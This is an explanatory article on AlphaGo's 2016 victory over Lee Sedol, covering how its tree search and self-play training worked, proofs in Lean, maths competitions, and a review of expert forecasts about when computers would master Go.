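# AlphaGo's 2016 victory, self-play training and expectations about AI in mathematics

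## Go, mathematical proof and recorded forecasts

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It had learned the game partly from records of human play and partly by playing against itself. Commentators have since credited the match with changing what people expected of artificial intelligence, in mathematics as well as in games. Judging whether it changed expectations about mathematics, and whether the new expectations were right, requires some knowledge of Go and mathematical proof, and some care with old forecasts.

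### The game of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture them. The British Go Association's *How to Play* gives a short set of rules. The liberties of a stone, or of a connected string of stones, are the empty points next to it, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string removes that string from the board. The ko rule stops players from capturing and recapturing the same stone endlessly. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and each then counts the empty points their own stones surround plus the stones they have captured. Moving first is worth about seven points to Black, so White receives compensation, called komi, which is often 7.5 points, with the half point ruling out draws.

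The difficulty lies in the number of possible games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimated that a typical game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each. That gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences (250^150), against about 10^123 for chess. A machine that had examined a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) gave about 200 choices and 300 turns, but quoted the same total of 10^360, which matches the figures of 250 and 150 instead.

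Chess is also far too large to search to the end, but computers mastered it by looking a limited number of moves ahead. A chess program scores each position it reaches with an evaluation function, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Even counting the pieces left on the board gives a usable score. Go has no comparably simple measure, because a player who is behind in territory often has the better strategic position in exchange, and a stone placed early can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best evaluation functions for Go in 2012 were still at a beginner's level.

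Amateur Go ranks start at around 30 kyu, count down to 1 kyu, then count up from 1 dan to 7 dan. Each rank of difference corresponds to one handicap stone, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins, up to a limit of nine. A 3 dan amateur who gives a 1 dan two stones should therefore win about half the time. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan, which spans only two or three stones in total. Researchers often rate programs using Elo, which turns a difference in points into a probability of winning. On the scale that Silver and colleagues used, a lead of 230 points means winning 79% of games, or roughly one amateur dan rank.

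### Tree search before AlphaGo

To make up for the lack of an evaluation function, programmers had the program judge a position by playing it out to the end many times, with fast, partly random moves for both sides, and counting how often each side won. The play in any single playout is poor, but the average result is informative because a position that wins under most reasonable continuations is usually a good one.

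Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, combines these playouts with a growing tree of possible continuations. In each simulated game, the program starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing the most promising move at every step. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it plays fast playout moves until the game ends. It then updates the win and visit counts for every position it passed through and adds one new position to the tree. After thousands of repetitions, the tree is deep where the moves look good and shallow elsewhere.

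Much depends on what "promising" means, since a good move can have bad luck in its first few playouts. The standard formula for scoring a move is

score = W/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W the number of those that it won, N the number that have passed through the position, and C a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the move's record so far and the second is a bonus for moves with few trials. Suppose that move A has won 60 of 100 simulations and move B has won 5 of 10. With C equal to 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the next simulation tries B, although A has the better record. Given enough simulations, and a large enough C, this procedure settles on the best move. "Enough" may be far more than any computer can run.

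The method brought rapid progress. Gelly and colleagues report that the strongest programs before 2006 ranked at 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server, and that by 2012 the program Zen ranked there at 4 dan, nine ranks higher and within the top 5% of some 30,000 ranked players. Programs still needed a large head start against professionals. In 2009 MoGo beat Zhou Junxun, a professional of the highest rank, with seven handicap stones. Another program, Fuego, beat him the same year without a handicap on a 9 by 9 board, so the size of the full board accounted for much of the difficulty. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) described the programs as still far weaker than the best humans, though the gap had narrowed greatly.

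### Learning from examples and from play

A tree search works better if the program can estimate which moves deserve attention and who is ahead. Programs usually learn to do both with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the output. A policy network gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value network estimates how likely a position is to end in success.

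In supervised learning, the network learns to reproduce labelled examples. It receives a Go position and the move a strong human chose there, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that move more probable. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It plays a whole game, and the training procedure makes every move it chose slightly more likely in future if it won, or slightly less likely if it lost. No one has to label the good moves, because over many games they appear more often on the winning side.

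In self-play, a program takes both colours or plays against an earlier version of itself. It can generate as many games as the computers allow, against an opponent of about its own strength. The idea was old by 2016. Silver and colleagues cite a neural network that had reached superhuman strength at backgammon through reinforcement learning, and similar attempts at Go on small boards that had reached only weak amateur level. The best Go programs of the time used move predictors fitted to expert games, but these were shallow, simple models.

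### Proofs in prose and in Lean

Mathematicians normally write informal mathematics, a mix of ordinary language and symbols that other people read and check. For example, *Parity and divisibility*, a chapter of an online textbook that presents its proofs in both prose and code, defines an integer as odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some integer k.

*Theorem.* The square of an odd number is odd. *Proof.* Let n be odd, so that n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd.

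Formal mathematics states the same thing in a language in which a computer checks every step. In Lean, a proof assistant in development since 2013, the theorem and its proof can look like this:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : ∃ k : ℤ, n = 2 * k + 1) :
    ∃ m : ℤ, n * n = 2 * m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first two lines state that if n is an integer and n = 2k + 1 for some k, then n × n = 2m + 1 for some m. The remaining lines are the proof, a series of commands called tactics. The first tactic takes the k that the assumption provides. The second sets m to 2k² + 2k, as in the prose. The third replaces n with 2k + 1, and the last does the algebra. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved, and the proof is complete when nothing remains. If the second tactic set m to 2k² + k instead, the algebra would fail and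 Lean would reject the proof.

*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's official textbook, explains that proof assistants require each step to rest on earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to the axioms. This is laborious because someone writing in Lean must either spell out steps that a human reader would skip as obvious or find a tactic that can fill them in. Mathematicians therefore formalized little of their work for a long time, and programs had few formal proofs to learn from. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, is an attempt to produce more.

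A Lean proof is only as reliable as its axioms and its statement. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025) demonstrates the first point by adding the axiom 2 = 3, after which Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 6. The statement causes more trouble in practice. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* point out that a proof assistant cannot guarantee that a statement means what the mathematician meant. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A theorem copied carelessly from paper can therefore become a different, possibly trivial theorem, so someone still has to read the statement.

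The checker can determine whether a proof is correct, as the rules of Go determine who won a game. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, made this case in a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. There is no automatic way to check the reasoning in a program's general prose, and people can only grade so much of it. Because the checker can pass or fail formal proofs in any quantity, a program can learn from the results much as AlphaGo learned from wins and losses.

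### The two competitions

Much of the evidence about AI in mathematics comes from student competitions. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is held every year, and each country may send up to six contestants, all under twenty and not yet at university. They sit two papers on successive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and require a good deal of invention but little knowledge beyond school mathematics. Markers award up to seven points for each solution, so a perfect score is 42. They read the whole argument, and a correct final answer without a proof earns little. About half the contestants win medals, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silver to three bronze, and the score needed for gold changes from year to year.

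The Putnam competition is for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It has twelve problems worth ten points each, split between two three-hour sessions, and its syllabus includes university subjects such as linear algebra and abstract algebra. Scores are low, and in some years the median has been one or zero out of 120.

Both contests use problems that somebody has already solved and that a gifted student can solve in an hour or two. Researchers have no assurance that their problems can be solved, or solved that quickly. Forecasting an Olympiad medal is therefore different from forecasting new theorems, even where people have taken the first as a sign of the second.

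### Evidence about expectations

People misremember what they expected once they know what happened, so records written at the time are much better evidence of the mood in 2016 than later recollections. Several kinds of record exist, but none is ideal.

In a survey, many people answer the same question at a known date. The results are usually summarized by the median forecast, the middle answer in the group, which is often the year by which respondents think an event is as likely as not. Answers can be spread over decades around the median, which a single year does not show. They also depend on who replies and how the question is worded. Asking for the year in which an event reaches a 50% chance can produce different forecasts from asking for its chance by a given year. A survey held after March 2016 cannot show that the match changed expectations unless similar people were asked a similar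 question beforehand.

Prediction sites such as Metaculus, where volunteers post probabilities and revise them as news arrives, are better at showing change because they keep a dated record of forecasts before and after an event. But Metaculus opened only in 2015, so it has little data from before the match. Its users are also self-selected, and their forecasts apply only to the exact conditions of each question. A question about an Olympiad gold medal may require that the program finish within the contest's time limit or that its code be public, so the probability is hard to interpret without reading the conditions.

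A bet shows that two people held their views firmly enough to risk money. It also puts limits on what each of them believed. Someone who risks $1 to win $9 presumably thinks the event has more than a 10% chance, though the bet does not show how much more. A bet is a poor guide to what a whole field thinks, because the two people sought each other out to disagree.

Published remarks are the most plentiful record of expectations, but the least precise. Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a win over a professional "at least a decade away", and writers have repeated the phrase ever since. Their paper cites works from 2000, 2002 and 2014 for this claim. A prediction of ten years or more made in 2000 was consistent with a win in 2015, so only the 2014 work, a magazine article, is much evidence of expectations shortly before the event. Vague terms also make some predictions hard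 to interpret. Marblestone predicts in an Asterisk essay that AI will be "winning the IMO within one to three years", which could mean a gold medal or the highest score.

A single forecast is also hard to judge when it is a probability. An event given a 10% chance can happen without the forecaster having made a mistake, and only a run of such events is good evidence of bad judgement. It is even harder to establish why a forecaster's views changed. Neural networks had made striking progress at recognising images and playing video games before AlphaGo appeared, so a forecaster who became more optimistic in 2016 may have been influenced by those results as much as by the match in Seoul.

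## AlphaGo: how it was trained and how it beat Lee Sedol

The first version of AlphaGo to play a professional, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Another version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol five months later. Silver and colleagues published the design of AlphaGo Fan in detail, but DeepMind described AlphaGo Lee only briefly, in a later paper, as a modified AlphaGo Fan.

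Both versions combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. A policy network reduced the number of moves the search had to consider in each position, and a value network reduced how far ahead it had to look. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan's networks in three stages, starting with human games and then using self-play.

### Imitating strong players

For the supervised learning stage, DeepMind collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS server by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. It kept one million positions for testing and trained the policy network on the rest, along with their rotations and mirror images. The network received the board as a 19 by 19 grid with 48 facts about every point, such as the colour of the stone there, its liberties and how recently someone had played it.

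After each small batch of positions, the training procedure adjusted the network's weights, written σ, by the rule

change in σ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ

where s is a position, a is the move that the human played there, and p(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to that move. The derivative on the right gives the direction in which to move each weight so that the human's move becomes more probable. The logarithm makes the adjustment large when the network had considered the move unlikely, and close to zero when the network already expected it. This stage took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

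The most accurate network predicted the human's move in 57.0% of the test positions, against 44.4% for the best result from any other research group at the time. It averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position and was too slow for AlphaGo's search. For matches, DeepMind used a smaller network that was right 55.4% of the time and took 4.8 milliseconds. The slower network won 69% of games against the smaller one when both simply played their predicted moves, but only 5% when each guided AlphaGo's search.

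DeepMind also trained a far simpler move predictor for the playouts. It matched the human player's move only 24.2% of the time but chose each move in two millionths of a second.

### Improving the policy by self-play

The reinforcement learning stage began with a copy of the human-trained policy network, which played against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind drew each opponent at random from a pool of these versions and added the current one after every 500 rounds of training. Playing only the latest version could have taught the network to exploit one opponent's habits instead of playing well in general.

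The rule for the new weights, ρ, was

change in ρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

where a is now the move that the network itself chose, and z is +1 if it went on to win the game and −1 if it lost. After a loss, z reverses the direction of the adjustment. Researchers call this method REINFORCE. It gives blunders credit whenever the network wins in spite of them, but over many games such errors tend to cancel out. DeepMind ran 10,000 rounds of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, in one day.

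When DeepMind ran the training sequence a second time, it replaced z with z minus the value network's estimate for the position. Winning from a good position then counted for less than winning from a bad one. Silver and colleagues reported that this gave a small improvement.

The network trained by self-play won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network it had started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ranked at 2 dan on KGS. The network used no search in these games, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

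Silver and colleagues compared that 85% with the 11% that the previous best network trained only on human moves had scored against Pachi. The 11% came from an older, weaker network, so the comparison doesn't show how much self-play improved AlphaGo. AlphaGo's own human-trained network won 55% of its games against Pachi in a separate tournament. Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move in that tournament, which made it a stronger opponent than in the 85% test, so self-play probably added no more than about 30 percentage points.

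### Learning to judge a position

The value network's output for a position, v(s), ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and the training procedure adjusted its weights, θ, by the rule

change in θ ∝ (z − v(s)) × ∂v(s) / ∂θ

The term in brackets is the size of the mistake. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the mistake is 0.8 and the weights move a lot in the direction that raises the prediction. If it had predicted 0.9, the weights would hardly move.

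DeepMind first trained the network to predict the winner from every position in each KGS game, but this failed. Consecutive positions differ by one stone, and all the positions in a game share the same result, so 200 positions from one game amount to little more than one example. The network could score well by memorising who had won each game. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on its training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

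DeepMind solved this by taking only one position from each game. That required far more games than the 160,000 from KGS, so DeepMind generated 30 million through self-play. In each game, the human-trained policy network played a random number of opening moves for both sides, for variety. The program then made one legal move completely at random, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. The training set kept only the position just after the random move and the final result. With this data, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer memorising games.

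The finished network judged a position almost as accurately as playing it out many times with the self-play network, using 15,000 times less computation. Go programs had lacked a usable evaluation function for decades, and this network largely provided one.

### How the search chose a move

At each position in its tree, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

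Q is the average result, from −1 to +1, of the simulations that have tried the move, and N is the number of those simulations. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, "total visits" is the number of simulations that have tried any move from the position, and c is a constant. The older formula gave all untried moves the same bonus. AlphaGo's bonus is proportional to P, so the search starts with moves that strong humans would consider.

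Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. Move A, an obvious human choice with P = 0.5, has an average result of 0.10 after 80 visits. Move B, which humans rarely play, has P = 0.05 and an average result of 0.20 after 19 visits. The last visit went to some other move.

A: 0.10 + 0.5 × 10 / 81 = 0.162

B: 0.20 + 0.05 × 10 / 20 = 0.225

The next simulation tries move B, although the policy network considered it ten times less likely than A.

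The result depends heavily on the constant c. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo used c = 5, which keeps the search closer to human habits. With that value, A would still lead in this example, by 0.409 to 0.325. But after ten times as many visits in the same proportions, the bonuses would have shrunk and B would lead by 0.241 to 0.199. The search therefore takes longer to find a good move that has a low P, but it can still find it.

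When a simulation reached a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate of that position with the result of one game that the fast move predictor played from there to the end. If the estimate was 0.4 and the game ended in a loss, counted as −1, the position scored 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. A single score is crude, but Q averages thousands of them.

When its time was up, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, which is A in the example, because a high average from only a few visits could be luck. But the match version kept searching if the most visited move didn't also have the highest average, which would give B time to overtake A. AlphaGo resigned when its best move had an average result below −0.8, equivalent to about a 10% chance of winning.

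### What self-play contributed

To find out how much each part of the program mattered, Silver and colleagues removed parts and rated what was left. Every version ran on one machine with five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network used a simpler predictor trained on human moves instead.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
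| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No (no search) | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

The strongest earlier program, Crazy Stone, rated 1,929 in the same tournament. The version of AlphaGo with a policy network and playouts but no value network learned nothing from self-play, since both parts were built from human games. It still rated 487 points higher than Crazy Stone and won 98% of their games, though it also had more powerful hardware. Adding the value network, which learned from self-play, raised the rating by another 474 points. So about half of AlphaGo Fan's lead over earlier programs came from more accurate imitation of humans and faster machines, and about half came from the value network.

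Self-play had also produced a policy network that won most of its games against the human-trained one. But AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network supplied P, so the final program used that network to guide the search. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one, but they did not test this explanation. The search has to consider alternatives, and if P is close to 1 for one move, the others get almost no bonus.

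The self-play network was more useful as a source of games. A value network trained on its games worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on games played by the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues gave no rating for the weaker version, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 474 points came from the improved policy and how many from having 30 million machine-made games. In the finished AlphaGo Fan, self-play taught the program to judge positions, but the program still learned which moves to consider from human games.

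### The match against Fan Hui

On one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. A larger version, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs across many machines, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. DeepMind used this larger version against Fan Hui.

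Fan was a 2 dan professional who had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. From 5 to 9 October 2015 he played one formal and one informal game against AlphaGo each day. In the formal games each side had an hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. The informal games had only the overtime periods. Fan chose these conditions, and the two sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

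AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. But Fan, who was near the bottom of the professional ranks, won two of the five informal games, which had faster time limits. AlphaGo's record over the week was 8–2.

### Changes before the match in Seoul

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists the main differences between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Fan's value network learned from games that the policy network played without search. AlphaGo Lee's learned from fast games that the complete program played against itself, using search to choose its moves. DeepMind repeated this cycle several times, so a better value network made the program stronger, and the stronger program produced better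 games for training the next value network.

The neural networks were also larger, and DeepMind trained them for longer. AlphaGo Lee evaluated positions faster because it ran on 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google had designed for neural networks.

In a later tournament at five seconds per move, AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan 3,144, which means that AlphaGo Lee should win about 97% of their games. Self-play clearly played a bigger part in AlphaGo Lee than in AlphaGo Fan, but no one has published an ablation that shows how much of the gain came from the new training games and how much from larger networks and faster chips. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the repeated cycle as an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games.

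### Games one to three

Lee Sedol was a 9 dan professional with 18 world titles. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, set out the conditions. Each player had two hours per game and then three overtime periods of 60 seconds, komi was 7.5 points, and the players would complete all five games whatever the score. The prize was $1 million. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. The game records kept by CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, give these results:

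| Game | Date (March 2016) | Black | Moves | Winner, by resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Lee | 186 | AlphaGo |
| 2 | 10 | AlphaGo | 211 | AlphaGo |
| 3 | 12 | Lee | 176 | AlphaGo |
| 4 | 13 | AlphaGo | 180 | Lee |
| 5 | 15 | Lee | 280 | AlphaGo |

Lee played an unusual opening in the first game. Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional who commentated on the match in English, was interviewed in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Edges Lee Sedol in Game 5 to Win Google DeepMind Challenge* (2016). He thought Lee was trying to take the program outside its database of openings. But AlphaGo had no such database. Its policy network had learned general patterns, so it could handle new positions. Lee himself got into trouble in the unfamiliar opening, mostly recovered, and then missed a strong move by AlphaGo at move 102. Redmond saw nothing original in AlphaGo's play that day and described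 it as "just plainly strong".

On Move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's on the side facing the centre, which Go players call a shoulder hit. The stone was on the fifth line from the edge, where a shoulder hit is rare because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Redmond said the move surprised him, and he was fairly sure it had surprised Lee too.

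Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Redmond gave the same figure and said one of DeepMind's programmers had found it in the program's files. The figure appears to be an estimate by the policy network, which had learned from human games, rather than a count of how often people had played such a move.

The search rule explains how AlphaGo could choose a move with such a low probability. If AlphaGo Lee used the same constant as AlphaGo Fan, an untried move with P = 0.0001 would have a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × √40,000 = 0.1 after 40,000 visits to the position. That is enough to compete with moves whose average result is about 0.1. Hassabis said after the third game that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions per second, so a move like this could get its first trial within a few seconds. That trial halves the bonus, and the search returns to the move only if the results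 are good. This fits Redmond's account that the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search until the analysis of the variations promoted it.

The reason the results were good is less certain. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the playouts used a predictor trained on human moves, so the high value must have come from the value network and therefore from self-play. This is plausible but does not quite follow, because a playout starts from the position after the unusual move, and ordinary moves from there may still win. The tree search could also have found the move's merits by looking further ahead. Deciding between these explanations would require the separate scores for the value network and the playouts.

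Commentators also disagree about how much the move mattered. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. The day after the game, Redmond thought that Lee had had a good chance of winning until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9 dan professional who commentated in Korean, blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime. The move itself was sound. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analysed the game with KataGo, a later Go program, which would have played the same move after one other exchange.

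In the third game Lee returned to his usual attacking style. He built a framework of stones to lure AlphaGo into a fight near his corner, but AlphaGo broke up much of it. He then started a large fight under the ko rule and lost it. AlphaGo had won the match with two games left. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Lee apologised afterwards and said that he had underestimated the program in game one, missed chances in game two and felt too much pressure in game three.

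### Move 78

Lee played White in the fourth game, which began with the same 11 moves as the second. He took territory along the edges while AlphaGo built a large framework in the centre, and AlphaGo had a good position for the first half of the game. Lee then played move 78 inside the framework. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79 and never recovered.

Google put the chance of move 78 being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Move 37. The two unlikely moves had opposite results because AlphaGo used its policy network to predict its opponent's moves as well as to suggest its own. In game two, the unlikely move was AlphaGo's own, and the search had time to examine it and found that it worked. In game four, the move was Lee's, and judging from the search rule, AlphaGo had probably searched it very little before he played it. DeepMind's team was still trying to explain the error the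 next day, and Hassabis said they would investigate it back in London.

The move's low probability cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo had time to search the position after Lee played it. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the figure did not collapse until move 87. So AlphaGo misjudged the position for eight moves after the move that beat it. Its training positions came from its own games, and few of them may have resembled this one.

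Commentators called move 78 brilliant during the game. After reviewing the position, Redmond became convinced that it "didn't actually work", meaning that the right reply would have refuted it. Lee won because AlphaGo answered the move badly, as happens in many games between people.

Once it was losing, AlphaGo made several strange moves that lost it more points. It had learned only from wins and losses, so a narrow defeat counted the same as a heavy one, and it could now win only if Lee made a mistake. Lee played accurately in overtime, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

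### The fifth game

Lee asked to play Black in the last game because he had already won with White. Fan (2016) writes in *Challenge Match* that AlphaGo preferred White. Fan, who had lost to AlphaGo in October, wrote this commentary for DeepMind with access to the program's estimates of its chances.

Those estimates differed from what people watching the game believed. At around move 58, AlphaGo let Lee capture a group of its stones. This looked like another blunder, but AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. Fan agreed that a human looking for the best move would call the choice foolish, but he found that AlphaGo was not behind and that it later used the dead stones. AlphaGo's estimate passed 70% by move 68, reached 84% at move 90 and stood at 92% at move 144. Redmond said it was difficult to tell who was ahead at any point.

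Both could be right, because the percentage is the probability of winning, not the margin. A player who is two points ahead with few moves left is almost certain to win if the remaining play is accurate. The estimates also deserve some caution, because AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances in the fourth game was 70% just after it made the losing mistake. This time AlphaGo kept its lead, and Lee resigned when he was about 2.5 points behind. The game lasted 280 moves, the longest of the match, and both players were in overtime by the end.

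## How surprising the Go result was

AlphaGo won about ten years earlier than some experts had forecast, but others had named dates close to the real one, and the ranks of earlier programs pointed to a win between 2015 and 2018. People often say that experts in general expected the win ten years later. As the match in Seoul began, for example, CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* reported that nobody in AI had expected a win over a professional "for another ten years or so".

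### Forecasts that were too late

The longest forecast dates from 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, told the New York Times that it might take a computer a hundred years to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The reporter revisited the remark in a 2016 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Hut did not work on AI, but some Go programmers shared his reasons. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, told the Times that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program would have to "play smart like a person".

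Other enthusiasts were more hopeful that year. Darren Cook asked a group of them when programs would reach 1 dan and when they would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher of about 1 dan, thought the answers too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet in 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that he lost 3–1 to another program, Zen, in January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline.

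David Levy had a better forecasting record than most. In 1968, as Scottish chess champion, he bet £500 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. He later picked 1997 as the year when a program would first beat a reigning world chess champion. For Go he said 2035 "or thereabouts". In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, written in February 2016, he explained that Go has a huge number of possible moves and that strong players often can't say why one position is better than another. He therefore did not see how programmers could get the experts' knowledge into a machine. AlphaGo's networks avoided this problem by learning from the moves and results of games, so no expert had to explain anything.

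Rémi Coulom's forecast carries the most weight because he had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs. In 2014 he told Wired that a win was about ten years away. The article, *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win* (2014), warned that even this might be too optimistic and reported that many Go players doubted a computer would ever win. Silver and colleagues cited this magazine article for their phrase "at least a decade away", so the best-known version of the claim relies heavily on one programmer's estimate.

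In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about ten years if they continued at that rate.

### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and about 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. During one panel, the moderator asked the audience how long computers would need to conquer Go. He started high and came down in steps of ten years. Hands went up at several points, including 50 years and 10 years. When he asked who expected it in less than ten, one man stood up, and people laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later.

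The vote is weak evidence of what the audience believed, though it makes a striking example of expert pessimism. When the moderator said "90 years", he may have meant "within 90 years" or "about 90 years from now". Someone who expected a win in eight years should have raised a hand at every call on the first reading, but only at the last call on the second. Some who raised their hands at ten years may have meant ten years or fewer, then taken "less than ten" to mean something much sooner. Many people never raised a hand, perhaps because they expected computers to fail for a century or because they didn't care to vote.

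The audience had also just heard a warning against early dates from Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess. He recalled a chess championship around 1980 at which the participants guessed when a computer would beat the world champion, and said that everyone but him had been far too optimistic. His own guess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late.

The laughter is probably better evidence than the count, since it shows that the room found a date within ten years absurd. But these were computer scientists of every kind, and few of them would have followed Go programs closely. Even the man who was right did not mention Go's recent progress, and instead cited advances in other areas, such as the analysis of facial expressions.

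### Forecasts that came close

In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and concluded that they would overtake the best humans in four years, which would have been one year before the 2016 match in Seoul. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage posted ten days before the match, collects this forecast and several others. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, when a superhuman Go program would exist. Bowling said it would take five years at most. Brundage also reports that game AI specialists met about a year before AlphaGo's win and generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

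Brundage called the claim that experts had been off by ten years "cherry-picked". He knew of no systematic survey about Go, and neither the pessimists nor the optimists were a representative sample. Some specialists gave no date. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who had developed the program Fuego, wrote in *Go-bot, Go* (2014) that progress had slowed over the previous few years but that they still expected programs to match the grand masters eventually.

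Their article shows that even a forecaster with roughly the right date could have been wrong about how a program would win. They thought the best way to judge a Go position was to skip evaluation entirely and rely on playouts. They also wrote that programs for playing games in general had tried to learn from games against themselves, without real success. Less than two years later, AlphaGo used a value network that had learned to evaluate positions from self-play.

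Adrian's Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015 and closed on 1 March 2016, with a final forecast of 90% from 131 people. The forecast appears to have been only about 20% before 27 January, when Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the win over Fan Hui. That match took place in 2015, so it did not settle the question, but forecasters now knew that a program could already beat a professional. Even 20% did not mean that forecasters thought a win was far off, because the question covered only 2016.

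Forecasts for the match against Lee Sedol were more cautious. On 8 March, the day before the first game, users of another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match, and Metaculus users gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. Hobby forecasters therefore already favoured AlphaGo when the match began, and most of the surprise had come six weeks earlier.

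### Extending the trend in ranks

Go ranks allow a simple check on all these dates, because one amateur rank corresponds to one handicap stone. According to Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Zen was ranked 5 dan on the KGS server in June 2012. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts professionals on the same scale by counting a 1 dan professional as an amateur of 6⅓ dan and each further professional rank as a third of a stone. A 9 dan professional such as Lee is then equal to a 9 dan amateur (6⅓ + 8 × ⅓ = 9), about four stones ahead of Zen. Someone who expected steady progress of one stone a year would have predicted that Zen would catch up in 2016.

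The answer changes with the starting point and the rate:

| Starting point | Stones behind | Stones gained per year | Catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen at 4 dan on KGS, late 2011 | 5 | 1.5 | early 2015 |
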